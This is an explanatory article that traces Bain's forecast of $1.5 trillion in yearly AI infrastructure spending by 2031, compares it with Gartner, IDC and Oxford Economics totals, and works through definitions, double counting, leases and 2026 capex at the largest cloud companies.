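# The estimate that AI spending is approaching $1.5 trillion a year, and how to check it against AI revenue

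## Where the $1.5 trillion figure comes from

Companies train and run AI models in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips. They have invested so much in them that economists now look for the effects in national statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper from the US Federal Reserve, describes a boom in data center investment and reports higher prices for inputs such as memory chips. It is still unclear how big the boom will get and whether AI can earn back the money. One figure used in arguments about these questions is the estimate that AI spending is approaching $1.5 trillion a year.

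The $1.5 trillion figure is a forecast for 2031, not a measure of current spending. Analysts at the consultancy Bain & Company wrote in September 2026 that yearly spending on AI infrastructure could reach that amount by then. AI infrastructure means data centers and the chips, memory, networking and power equipment in them. The figure doesn't include what businesses and consumers pay for AI software and services.

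Those conditions are easy to miss in the headline that the technology news site TechRadar ran on October 4, 2026: "AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year, creating a huge revenue gap". The article, Udinmwen's *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse* (2026), almost certainly draws on Bain & Company's work. TechRadar tags it with Bain's name, and the other titles it appears under mention $6 trillion and the year 2031, which both come from Bain.

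### Bain and its report

Bain published its analysis on September 29, 2026, on a web page titled *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026). The page is part of the company's Global Technology Report, the seventh in an annual series according to Business Standard's *Bain* (2026), an agency story from the same day. Dina (2026) writes in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, an article for The Next Web, that the $1.5 trillion covers new data centers and computing capacity, plus upgrades to the chips, memory and networking that companies have already installed. Because it includes upgrades, spending would continue even in a year when nobody built anything new.

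Bain & Company is a management consultancy, separate from the investment firm Bain Capital. It sells advice to technology companies and to investors, including private equity funds that want an opinion on a company before they buy it, so some of the people most interested in a forecast of AI spending are its customers or potential customers. The report's main conclusion is that gains in employee productivity will not pay for the data centers and that the industry needs new products, which is the sort of problem a company might hire a consultancy to work on. Bain's press release for the previous year's edition described most companies as stuck in AI experimentation while the leaders pulled ahead. Bain's commercial interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to check the number against sources with other interests.

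The forecast also changes considerably between editions. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power* (2025) concluded that $500 billion of yearly investment would require $2 trillion of yearly revenue to support it. Both numbers are three times as large in the 2026 edition. Required revenue is still four times investment, so the whole increase in required revenue comes from a higher estimate of spending.

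### What dropped out on the way to the headline

The first press accounts kept the date and the word "infrastructure", but they differed on how firm the forecast was. The National published Bloomberg's story as *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026) within an hour of Bain's own publication, with a photo caption that put spending at "as much as $1.5 trillion by 2031". Dina and the agency story in Business Standard both used "could reach". Two days later, in *Here's how AI could pay for itself* on the trade site ITPro, Kobie (2026) wrote that spending "will top $1.5 trillion by 2031", which turned a possible maximum into a minimum.

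TechRadar's headline also omits the year, so "racing toward" could refer to 2027 as easily as 2031. The page's browser title does include 2031, but as the date for the $6 trillion of revenue that Bain thinks the industry would need, and it doesn't mention the $1.5 trillion.

Omitting "infrastructure" is more misleading, because other firms publish much higher estimates of total AI spending. The research firm Gartner (2025) forecast in September 2025 that the world would spend nearly $1.5 trillion on AI that year, counting phones, PCs, software and services along with data center equipment. By November 2026, Gartner's total for 2026 was about $2.75 trillion, according to a table in *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Someone who took the TechRadar headline literally would conclude that AI spending was still rising toward $1.5 trillion a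 year, but by Gartner's broad count it had passed that level well before the headline appeared.

Bain's report says the largest AI data centers double in size and cost about every 12 to 16 months. The figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, and Dina repeats it with that attribution. The National's summary line and Kobie's article keep the range but drop the word "largest". The title of Udinmwen's article in Apple News, which ends with "AI data center costs are doubling every 12 months", also drops "largest" and keeps only the faster end of the range.

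Bain expects the five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), to invest $780 billion in 2026. Kobie points out that this includes some investment unrelated to AI, so it is only a rough starting point. Bain's forecast for 2031 is $1.5 trillion, which is less than one doubling in five years. If the 2026 figure doubled every 12 months, it would reach about $25 trillion in 2031, and if it doubled every 16 months, it would reach more than $10 trillion.

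The two statements are compatible because the size of the largest site can grow much faster than the total. According to Kobie, Meta's 600-megawatt Prometheus data center cost about $24 billion, and Bain expects a site 15 times that size to cost $200 billion in 2030. 金融界's *贝恩最新研究：AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底* (2026), a detailed summary on a Chinese financial site, places that campus at the end of 2030. Fifteenfold growth in roughly five years is a doubling every 15 months, in line with the Epoch AI data. The cost grows only about eightfold over the same period, doubling roughly every 20 months, so on these projections even the most expensive sites will not double in cost every 12 months.

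Bain estimates that existing kinds of AI product could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* correctly describes this as money that applications "could generate", but the summary the magazine wrote for search engines contains another error, calling it "today's $1.2–$1.8 trillion in AI revenue". A reader who saw only the summary would think AI companies already earn that much, and would badly underestimate how far revenue has to grow.

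### Four figures near $1.5 trillion

A search for the number turns up several similar figures, including Gartner's forecast for 2025 and its figure for AI infrastructure alone in 2026. EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026) gives the infrastructure figure as $1.563 trillion. Gartner's press release is consistent with this. It gives $2.4 trillion for 2027, a 53% increase over 2026, which implies a little under $1.6 trillion for 2026.

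The last of the four comes from TechRadar itself, which published Collins's *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (2026) on October 15, 11 days after the article about Bain. The summary of Collins's article puts the cost of AI infrastructure "so far" at $1.5 trillion, a running total over several years. It has no evident connection with Bain's report. The article's other two numbers, $2.5 trillion and 250 million jobs, probably come from Ivezic's *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (2026), which came out in September and includes both.

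| Amount | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | The year 2031 (forecast) | AI infrastructure | Bain, as reported by Dina |
| $1.479 trillion | The year 2025 (forecast of September 2025) | All AI spending, including phones, PCs, software and services | Gartner |
| $1.563 trillion | The year 2026 (forecast of November 2026) | AI infrastructure, with a wider range of equipment | Gartner, as reported by EconoTimes |
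| $1.5 trillion | All years up to October 2026 | AI infrastructure, running total | Collins |

The running total is at least plausible. Morales's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026), published by the hardware site Tom's Hardware at the end of July 2026, puts spending so far at more than $1 trillion, with a further $745 billion expected "in 2026 alone". At an even pace, the total would reach nearly $1.2 trillion by mid-October if the first trillion includes the early months of 2026, or close to $1.6 trillion if it stops at the end of 2025. Collins's figure falls toward the upper end of that range.

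Bain's and Gartner's figures for "AI infrastructure" are harder to reconcile. Gartner expects the world to spend more in 2026 than Bain expects it to spend in 2031, even though Bain's report describes rising spending. The two firms must be using the same term to count different things.

### A $10 billion data center

The terms in these estimates are easier to follow with one example. Take a data center that costs $10 billion.

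The industry measures a site's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). At $24 billion for 600 MW, Prometheus costs $40 billion per gigawatt. Kobie reports the same rate for the sites now in progress, which cost $40 billion to $80 billion for 1 to 2 GW. At that rate, $10 billion buys 250 MW.

A separate calculation using Goldman Sachs's cost assumptions gives almost the same answer. The bank assumes that each AI chip, including its share of the server around it, costs $80,500 and needs 3 kilowatts of power. Cooling and other overheads raise that to 3.6 kilowatts, so a 250 MW site can power about 69,000 chips, which cost $5.6 billion. The building adds about $3.8 billion, at $15 million per megawatt, and a new power supply adds another $0.6 billion, at $2,500 per kilowatt. The total is almost exactly $10 billion. More than half of that is computing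 equipment, so a change in chip prices can greatly change the cost per gigawatt.

The whole $10 billion is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money a company spends on assets that last for years. The company pays it while the site is being built but subtracts it from profit gradually, over the years it expects to use each asset. The amount subtracted each year is called depreciation. If the company expects the computing equipment to last five years and the building and power supply 20, depreciation is about $1.1 billion a year for the equipment and $0.2 billion for the rest, or roughly $1.3 billion in all. If the equipment is out of date after three years, total depreciation rises to about $2.1 billion a year, even though the company has spent the same amount.

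When the equipment reaches the end of its life, the building still works, but the owner has to decide whether to replace the old chips. Replacing them at similar prices would take another $5.6 billion in capex and add no floor space. Bain counts this as upgrade spending in its $1.5 trillion figure.

AI companies often quote annualized revenue, which scales up the latest month or quarter to a full year. If the owner rents out computing power and takes in $30 million in January, and sales grow by $20 million each month to reach $250 million in December, it earns $1.68 billion over the calendar year. Its annualized revenue in December is $3 billion, 12 times that month's sales. Annualized revenue gives a better idea of the current size of a fast-growing company, but it is more than the company has received in any year so far, and sales may not stay at the December level.

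The same data center can therefore look ruinous or healthy depending on which numbers a writer compares. Its $10 billion of capex is about six times its $1.68 billion of revenue. But subtracting $1.3 billion of depreciation from $3 billion of annualized revenue leaves more than half the revenue to pay for electricity, staff and interest.

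## Deciding what counts as AI spending

Gartner expects the world to spend more on AI infrastructure in 2026 than Bain expects it to spend in 2031, mainly because Gartner includes smartphones and personal computers in the category. Gartner probably also counts many AI chips twice, once when the chip maker sells them and again when someone buys the server that contains them. Choices like these explain most of the difference between published totals, which for 2025 range from $318 billion to almost $1.8 trillion.

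Bain's $1.5 trillion covers only data centers and the equipment in them, including upgrades. It leaves out consumer devices, the salaries of AI developers, software, and services such as chatbot subscriptions.

Definitions also matter in longer forecasts. *AI infrastructure spending forecasts compared* (2026), a Software Strategies Blog post by an employee of the software company Dassault Systèmes, covers figures from 12 firms. The highest yearly forecast for 2030 is 3.1 times the lowest, and the post attributes most of that gap to differences in what the forecasts count. Uncertainty about the future also contributes. Within six months, the research firm Dell'Oro raised its forecast of data center investment in 2030 from $1.7 trillion to more than $3 trillion, using the same measure.

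### What Gartner's $2.75 trillion contains

Gartner's November 2026 forecast divides AI spending into nine categories. The amounts below are in billions of dollars. The server figures come from Gartner's press release, and the rest come from IT之家.

| Category | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 1,563 | 2,397 |
| *of which AI-optimized servers* | *527.6* | *957.2* |
| AI services | 576 | 746 |
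| AI software | 458 | 649 |
| AI cybersecurity | 51 | 86 |
| AI agents and assistants | 30 | 67 |
| Generative AI models | 28 | 51 |
| Platforms for data science and machine learning | 26 | 35 |
| Platforms for developing AI applications | 10 | 12 |
| AI data | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **2,746** | **4,050** |

Models are only 1% of the 2026 total. Spending on services, which includes paying consultants to plan AI projects, prepare data and connect new systems to old ones, is about 20 times as large. Spending on servers increases by more dollars than spending on any other single product. But Gartner says rising memory prices are making AI servers more expensive, so some of the extra $430 billion in 2027 will pay for the same machines at higher prices.

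The infrastructure line is harder to interpret because servers make up only a third of it in 2026. In May 2026, Gartner listed the rest as network equipment, AI processing chips, devices, and "AI-optimized IaaS" (infrastructure as a service), which means computing power rented from a cloud company. In August, Gartner estimated this rental market at $42 billion for 2026. Subtracting servers and rentals from the line's $1,563 billion total leaves nearly $1 trillion for network equipment, chips and devices.

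The November table doesn't divide that trillion any further, but the September 2025 forecast, which put the 2025 total at nearly $1.5 trillion, gives an idea of what is in it. For 2026, Gartner then expected buyers to spend $393 billion on smartphones that can run generative AI, $144 billion on AI PCs and $268 billion on AI processing chips. Smartphones were the largest line in the table, ahead of servers at $330 billion.

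Another Gartner forecast confirms that the infrastructure line extends well beyond data centers. Gartner forecasts $878.5 billion of spending on "data center systems" in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. That category covers servers, storage and network equipment for every purpose, including ordinary databases and websites. If AI infrastructure consisted only of data center equipment, it would be smaller than this, but it is almost $700 billion larger.

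Subtracting the 2025 estimates for phones, PCs and separately counted chips lowers Gartner's infrastructure figure for 2026 from $1,563 billion to about $757 billion. The adjustment is rough because it subtracts year-old estimates from a new total, but it resolves most of the conflict with Bain. Bain's figure for 2031 is about twice the adjusted Gartner figure for 2026, as one would expect if spending is rising.

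The two measures still don't match, because Gartner doesn't list buildings or power equipment as infrastructure. For the $10 billion data center in the earlier example, Gartner would count only the $5.6 billion of computing equipment, while Bain would count the full $10 billion.

### Old products under a new label

The Next Platform's *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending* points out that products move into the AI category when they gain AI functions, even minor ones. A phone that does little AI work can therefore enter Gartner's total, and so can business software. If a company renews its accounting package after the supplier adds an AI assistant, the purchase can count as AI spending even if the price hasn't changed.

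Gartner's wider forecasts suggest that relabeling is common. In July 2026, Gartner expected all spending on information technology (IT) to grow by 14.2% to $6.37 trillion, an increase of about $790 billion. In May, it had expected AI spending alone to grow by $831 billion. Unless the AI total includes a lot of money that the IT total leaves out, spending on everything else in IT has to shrink. Some buyers may be cutting other purchases to pay for AI, but the growth in AI spending also includes things they would have bought anyway.

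### How the 2026 forecast changed

Gartner has raised its estimate for 2026 in every edition. It forecast $2.52 trillion in January 2026 and $2.59 trillion in May. The September figure was $2.7 trillion, according to *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels* (Gibson, 2026), an article on the trade site IT-Online.

Each forecast also implies a total for 2025, which is the 2026 amount divided by one plus the growth rate. For January, $2.52 trillion divided by 1.44 is $1.75 trillion. When a headline gives only a total and a growth rate, this calculation shows whether the forecaster has changed the 2025 total as well as the forecast.

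| Edition | Forecast for 2026 | Growth over 2025 | Implied 2025 total | 2025 total in Gartner's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, September 2025 | $2.02 trillion | 36.8% | $1.48 trillion | $1.479 trillion |
| Gartner, January 2026 | $2.52 trillion | 44% | $1.75 trillion | $1.757 trillion |
| Gartner, May 2026 | $2.59 trillion | 47% | $1.76 trillion | $1.765 trillion |
| Gibson, September 2026 | $2.7 trillion | 49.5% | $1.81 trillion | — |

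The last implied total is the least certain, because the $2.7 trillion figure is given to only two digits. Depending on how Gartner shortened the number, the 2025 base could be from about $1.77 trillion to $1.87 trillion.

The biggest change came between September 2025 and January 2026, when Gartner's total for 2025 rose by $279 billion, or 19%. Two thirds of 2025 was already over by September, so unexpected spending is unlikely to explain a revision of that size. Gartner also reorganized its categories between the two estimates. From the first table to the second, services rose by $157 billion, the products that Gartner now groups as infrastructure by $81 billion, and software and related tools by about $40 billion. The services figure grew by more than half in those four months, probably because it now includes work that Gartner used to classify as something else.

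The revisions since January look more like real changes in expectations. Between January and November, the total forecast for 2026 rose by $218 billion, and infrastructure accounted for $197 billion of that. The forecast for services fell slightly. Gartner raised its 2027 infrastructure forecast by 37% over the same ten months, from $1.75 trillion to $2.4 trillion.

Even so, the categories kept changing. *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in September Gartner took some AI agents and assistants out of the software line and added ones that consumers use. Gartner also raised its 2026 growth forecast for generative AI models from 110% in May to 117% in September, but the forecast amount fell from $33 billion in May to $28 billion in November. This may be because Gartner moved some model spending to another line or lowered its estimate for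 2025.

### Two much smaller totals

The market research firm IDC also publishes a figure for "AI infrastructure" that counts only servers and storage. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) puts spending at $318 billion in 2025, more than double the $153 billion of 2024. For 2026, IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) forecasts $497 billion. Servers were 97.6% of spending in the first quarter.

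IDC (2025) counts spending on a system if companies use it to develop AI, run AI models, or run traditional software with some AI functions, even if the system has no AI chips. IDC reports that the largest cloud companies now run some models on clusters of ordinary processors to save money, and it includes those clusters. The part about traditional software leaves room for judgment, since more and more of that software has AI functions.

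Gartner's and IDC's infrastructure totals for 2026 differ by a factor of three, mainly because the two firms disagree about what to count besides AI servers. Their server estimates are close. If servers keep their 97.6% share of IDC's total, its forecast includes about $485 billion of them, compared with Gartner's $528 billion. Part of that gap may be due to timing, since Gartner's figure is four months newer and forecasters were raising their numbers throughout the year.

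Oxford Economics, a forecasting and consulting firm, starts from the budgets of businesses that use AI. In *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* (2026), it estimates that AI spending was $340 billion in 2025, less than a fifth of Gartner's figure, and forecasts about $3 trillion by 2035. The money goes mainly to IT services, software, cloud computing and hardware. By this measure, AI was under 4% of businesses' technology spending in 2025. The Next Platform, using Gartner's data, calculated that AI was 31.7% of all IT spending that year.

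The $340 billion estimate almost certainly leaves out most of the servers that cloud companies buy. If it included them, IDC's $318 billion of servers and storage would leave only about $22 billion for services and software. The breakdown by industry also suggests that these servers are left out. Oxford Economics names IT and programming, finance, and professional services as leading sectors, each with more than $40 billion of AI spending. If the IT sector's figure included the cloud companies' servers, it would be far larger than the other two.

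The IDC and Oxford Economics totals for 2025 are only $22 billion apart, but they cover largely different spending. IDC mostly measures what cloud companies pay for machines, while Oxford Economics mostly measures what other businesses pay to use AI.

### Counting the same server more than once

Adding up different kinds of AI spending can also count the same money several times. Suppose a chip maker sells $250,000 of AI chips to a server maker, which builds them into a server and sells it to a cloud company for $400,000. The cloud company rents the server to a software firm for $160,000 a year. The software firm uses it to run an AI assistant and collects $240,000 a year from consumers. Each of these four sales could be counted in a different Gartner category.

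| Sale | Price | Gartner category | Value the seller adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $250,000 | AI processing chips | $250,000 |
| Server | $400,000 | AI-optimized servers | $150,000 |
| One year of rental | $160,000 | AI-optimized IaaS | $160,000 |
| One year of subscriptions | $240,000 | AI agents and assistants | $240,000 − $160,000 = $80,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,050,000** | | **$640,000** |

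The right-hand column follows the method of national accounts, which subtract from each seller's revenue what it paid for the things it used up or resold. The cloud company doesn't subtract the price of the server, because the server is a long-lasting investment. To keep the example short, the chip maker has no suppliers. The column's total equals the $400,000 that the cloud company invested plus the $240,000 that consumers paid. The other $410,000 is double counting, because the server's price already includes the chips and the subscriptions already pay for the rental.

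The number of entries depends on who owns the server. John-David Lovelock, who leads Gartner's forecasts, explained in The Next Platform's *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner’s AI Spending Forecast* (2025) that when Microsoft runs its Copilot assistant on its own machines, nothing is recorded under rented infrastructure (IaaS) because nobody pays rent. The revenue appears under email and office software instead. The largest cloud companies use much of their capacity for their own products, which keeps the IaaS line small.

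It is unclear whether Gartner removes the overlap between chips and servers, and Gartner doesn't address the question in its press releases. When The Next Platform asked about the chip line, Lovelock replied, "This is a spending forecast, not a value-add projection." He added that it represents the money chip companies will make and the money server companies will make. The more natural reading is that Gartner counts both companies' sales in full, as in the middle column of the example. The Next Platform instead took him to mean that the lines don't overlap, reasoning that Gartner couldn't otherwise add them into one total.

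IDC's data support that second reading. The Next Platform assumed no overlap and added Gartner's figures for chips, servers and rentals to get $495 billion of AI data center hardware for 2025. IDC later put AI servers and storage for that year at $318 billion, including machines that cloud companies order directly from manufacturers. IDC's figure is much closer to Gartner's $268 billion for servers alone than to the combined total. Some of the chips could have gone into phones and PCs, but then they would overlap with Gartner's figures for those devices instead.

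Including consumer devices affects the spending total more than double counting chips and rentals does, even in the worst case. In the September 2025 table, phones and PCs made up 27% of the 2026 total, while chips and rentals made up 15%. Totals of AI revenue also include overlap, and the problem is often more serious there.

### Questions to put to any total

The first step is to check which year a number refers to. Bain's $1.5 trillion is for 2031, and Oxford Economics' $3 trillion is for 2035. Gartner expects its own total to pass $4 trillion in 2027, but that total covers more kinds of spending, so the lower figures for later years don't mean that AI spending will fall.

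A reader also needs to know what the total includes, from chips and buildings to software and consulting, since even a figure for "AI infrastructure" may include smartphones. It also matters whether the total adds up sales between companies in the same supply chain.

It also matters whether the number is a forecast or an outcome. Outcomes are more reliable, although the share spent on AI still has to be estimated. Gibson (2026), in *Server revenue hits new record high*, reports IDC's finding that manufacturers sold $166.3 billion of servers of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, up 35.7% from the first. This implies first-quarter sales of about $123 billion, of which AI servers were roughly 71%. If that share held, AI servers brought in almost $120 billion in the second quarter. To meet IDC's full-year forecast, AI server sales would then need to be about $140 billion in each of the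 two remaining quarters, which is demanding but plausible.

Finally, it matters who is spending the money. Lovelock said in Gartner's May release that technology companies and hyperscalers had driven most AI spending up to that point, and that other businesses had yet to spend heavily. When a customer such as a bank pays for an AI service, the payment is revenue for an AI company, but a cloud company that buys servers is betting that such customers will come.

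## Adding up what companies spend now

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet are on course to spend a little over $800 billion on capex in 2026, up from about $450 billion in 2025. Part of that money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but many other companies also build AI data centers. Allowing for both, AI infrastructure spending in 2026 is probably between $700 billion and $950 billion. Bain's $1.5 trillion for 2031 is about one and a half to two times that.

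### Capex at the five largest spenders

The table gives amounts in billions of dollars. The 2025 totals come from the companies' own results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the 2026 figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft's 2026 figures come from the Fortune article *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026), and Oracle's latest quarterly figure comes from *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The latest quarter is July to September for every company except Oracle, whose quarter ended in August.

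| Company | 2025 | Latest quarter | Expected for 2026 | Outlook for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 131 | 78.7 | about 220 | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | 91 | 51.4 | 195–205 | "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | 118 | 45.2 | about 170 | No dollar figure |
| Meta | 72 | 34.9 | 135–145 | Substantial investment, no range yet |
| Oracle | 35 | 28.5 | about 87 (estimate) | — |
| **Total** | **447** | **238.7** | **807–827** | |

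Oracle's spending has to be estimated because its fiscal year ends in May. In December 2025, Oracle expected to spend about $50 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026. It had spent $20.5 billion in the first half, which left almost $30 billion for December to May. Adding the $28.5 billion it spent from June to August, and assuming the same amount for September to November, gives about $87 billion for the 12 months.

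The sum is 3% to 6% higher than the $780 billion that Bain expects the five companies to spend in 2026. The difference may come entirely from Oracle. In July, the other four companies' forecasts totaled $720 billion to $745 billion. Adding the $50 billion for Oracle's fiscal year gives $770 billion to $795 billion, and Bain's figure is near the middle of that range. Bain doesn't explain its calculation, but its starting point is sound whether or not Oracle accounts for the difference.

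The four largest spenders had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, according to Fitzgerald. If they spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, their total for the year will be about $725 billion, which is within their forecasts. Spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier.

Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Analysts' forecasts are higher. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Melissa Otto of S&P Global put capex on technology infrastructure at $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Gerut adds the 2026 and 2027 figures and calls the total nearly $2 trillion spent on AI, which is an overstatement if the figures include everything the companies build.

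### Fiscal years

Microsoft's fiscal year begins in July, so its fiscal 2026 runs from July 2025 to June 2026. Its capex over those 12 months was about $147 billion, $23 billion less than it expects for calendar 2026. Adding Microsoft's fiscal 2026 figure to Amazon's calendar 2026 figure would therefore understate the calendar-year total by that amount.

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, now gives a forecast for the calendar year, which avoids the problem. In October she lowered it from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late. Most of that $5 billion will probably be counted in 2027 instead.

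### Leased equipment and buildings

Companies often lease data centers instead of buying them. If a lease lasts for most of an asset's useful life, accountants usually call it a finance lease and treat it as a purchase paid for with a loan. Shorter or more flexible leases are operating leases, and their rent counts as a running cost, not capex.

Companies count even finance leases differently. Microsoft includes the value of a finance lease in its capex when the lease begins. Meta includes only the principal it repays, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). On a ten-year, $10 billion lease, Microsoft would add $10 billion to its capex in the first year, while Meta would add an average of $1 billion a year.

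Microsoft has two capex figures for the same quarter because of leases and the timing of payments. It reported $45.2 billion in total but paid $39.4 billion in cash, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Both figures are correct, but a sum of several companies' capex should use the same kind of figure for each company where possible.

In Amazon's row of the table, the $220 billion forecast is for cash capex, while the $78.7 billion for the quarter includes finance leases. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon had spent roughly $177 billion by the end of September, so it would end the year at $220 billion only if spending fell to about $43 billion in the fourth quarter. That is unlikely because Amazon expects to spend more in 2027. With leases included, Amazon's total for 2026 will probably be well above $220 billion.

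Some data center construction doesn't appear in the tenant's capex until years later. Meta owns 20% of two projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that together should cost $41 billion. Outside investors are providing the other $33 billion or so. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. The builders are spending the money now, so a count of current spending should include it, but a count based only on Meta's accounts would miss most of it.

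A total can also include the same data center twice. When Microsoft takes out a finance lease on a data center that a developer has just built, the developer's construction costs and Microsoft's lease can both count as capex.

### The part that isn't for AI

Amazon is the easiest case because it also runs a huge delivery business. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for 65% of Amazon's spending in the third quarter ($51.1 billion of $78.7 billion) and about 79% in the second. Applying those two shares to the whole year suggests that $45 billion to $75 billion of Amazon's 2026 capex is for warehouses, vehicles and other non-cloud spending.

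That leaves roughly $730 billion to $780 billion of data center spending by the five companies. Some of it is for ordinary websites, databases and email, and none of the five reports that part separately. Alphabet attributes the "vast majority" of its capital spending to technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments. Microsoft buys both AI chips and conventional processors, and the conventional processors can be used for AI or for ordinary computing.

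AI spending is getting harder to separate from other data center spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that customers who spend more on AI also use more ordinary computing, storage and networking. A bank might rent a database only because its new AI assistant needs one. Counting 80% to 95% of data center spending as AI spending seems reasonable, and gives about $585 billion to $740 billion for the five companies.

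### Spenders outside the five

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, forecast in February 2026 that it would spend $30 billion to $35 billion on capex that year. That is more than Meta spent in 2023, but only about 4% of the five companies' total. CoreWeave rents much of its capacity to companies such as Microsoft and Meta, so some of its spending may already be in their figures as finance leases.

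SpaceX's AI division, formerly the separate company xAI, builds its own data centers. If they cost $40 billion per gigawatt, as Meta's Prometheus site does, each gigawatt added in a year would raise the total by about 5%. SpaceX's overall capex would overstate its AI spending because it also includes rockets and satellites.

The largest Chinese technology companies spend much less than the American ones. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. That averages about $18 billion a year, which Amazon spends in three weeks, though Alibaba may have increased its spending since then.

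State-backed projects are the hardest to count because governments tend to announce budgets that cover many years and include money they hope to attract from companies. The European Union's InvestAI plan of February 2025 aims for €200 billion, but €150 billion of that is supposed to come from private investors. Dividing such a plan evenly across its years would give an unreliable figure for 2026.

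Gartner's worldwide forecast of $878.5 billion for all data center equipment in 2026 sets a ceiling on AI equipment spending. Equipment accounts for about 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending and about 75% of Microsoft's capex. If the average for the five companies is 70%, they are buying $510 billion to $545 billion of the equipment in Gartner's forecast. That leaves $330 billion to $370 billion for the rest of the world, including ordinary servers for banks, hospitals and ministries.

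Given that ceiling, a plausible figure for AI infrastructure spending outside the five companies, including buildings, is $100 billion to $200 billion. Adding the five companies' $585 billion to $740 billion gives the range of roughly $700 billion to $950 billion for 2026.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's payments for rented computing don't belong in this sum, because the cloud companies' capex already includes the servers they rent out. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German article written with the help of AI. If that is right, adding a year of payments at that rate to Microsoft's capex would overstate the total by about $40 billion. Only the data centers and equipment that AI companies buy for themselves should be added to the cloud companies' capex.

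### Money promised but not yet spent

Contracts for future years involve much larger sums. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, when it filed to go public. That is more than all five companies will spend on capex in 2026, but Anthropic will pay it over many years, and much of it is rent.

Herrera reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033, or about $6.8 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the computing. This commitment is part of the total, but almost none of it is 2026 spending.

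Suppliers report the same contracts as backlog, which is signed business they haven't yet delivered. Microsoft's backlog is $677 billion, according to its earnings release, *FY27 Q1*. Oracle's is $664 billion. Anthropic's $44.9 billion commitment should be included in Microsoft's figure, so adding customers' commitments to suppliers' backlogs counts the same contracts twice.

Cloud companies in turn make commitments to their suppliers. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, along with $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that haven't started. The total is more than five times its expected capex for 2026, but it also includes energy and inventory. Alphabet sells some of the AI chips it designs, and chips it buys for resale won't count as capex.

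Commitments are useful evidence of spending over the next few years, because a company can't easily back out of a signed contract. But they are a poor guide to spending in any one year unless the company also discloses when each payment is due.

### How much of the increase is higher prices

Higher prices can raise a company's spending without giving it more computing. Microsoft spent about three quarters of its third-quarter capex on short-lived assets, mainly processors and AI chips, and Hood said the amount included higher memory and storage costs, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*).

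A year earlier, short-lived equipment made up only about half of Microsoft's $34.9 billion in total capex (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Spending on it therefore rose from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. The late deliveries of outside capacity may explain some of the fall. Higher memory prices affect equipment most, so the number of machines Microsoft bought probably grew by less than the 94% increase in spending on them.

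The $10 billion data center from the first section contains $5.6 billion of computing equipment. Suppose memory makes up a fifth of that, or $1.1 billion, and its price doubles. The site now costs $11.1 billion, so capex has risen by 11% with no increase in computing power.

Dividing growth in spending by growth in prices gives an estimate of growth in the quantity bought. The four largest companies spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. If the average price of what they bought rose by 11%, the quantity rose by 66% (1.84 ÷ 1.11 = 1.66). If the average price rose by 25%, the quantity rose by 47%. Both price increases are illustrations, but even with the larger one, most of the spending growth would come from buying more.

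Better chips have the opposite effect. If a new chip costs 20% more but does twice the work, the buyer gets more computing per dollar. Measuring new capacity in gigawatts avoids the problem of changing prices but misses improvements in the chips. Microsoft added 24 data centers in its latest quarter, according to 陆, but counting data centers is less informative because they vary enormously in size.

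### Where the money comes from

AI revenue doesn't yet cover this spending, so companies must find most of the money elsewhere. The largest source is cash from their older businesses, such as advertising, software and retail. Free cash flow, the usual measure of what is left over, is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex.

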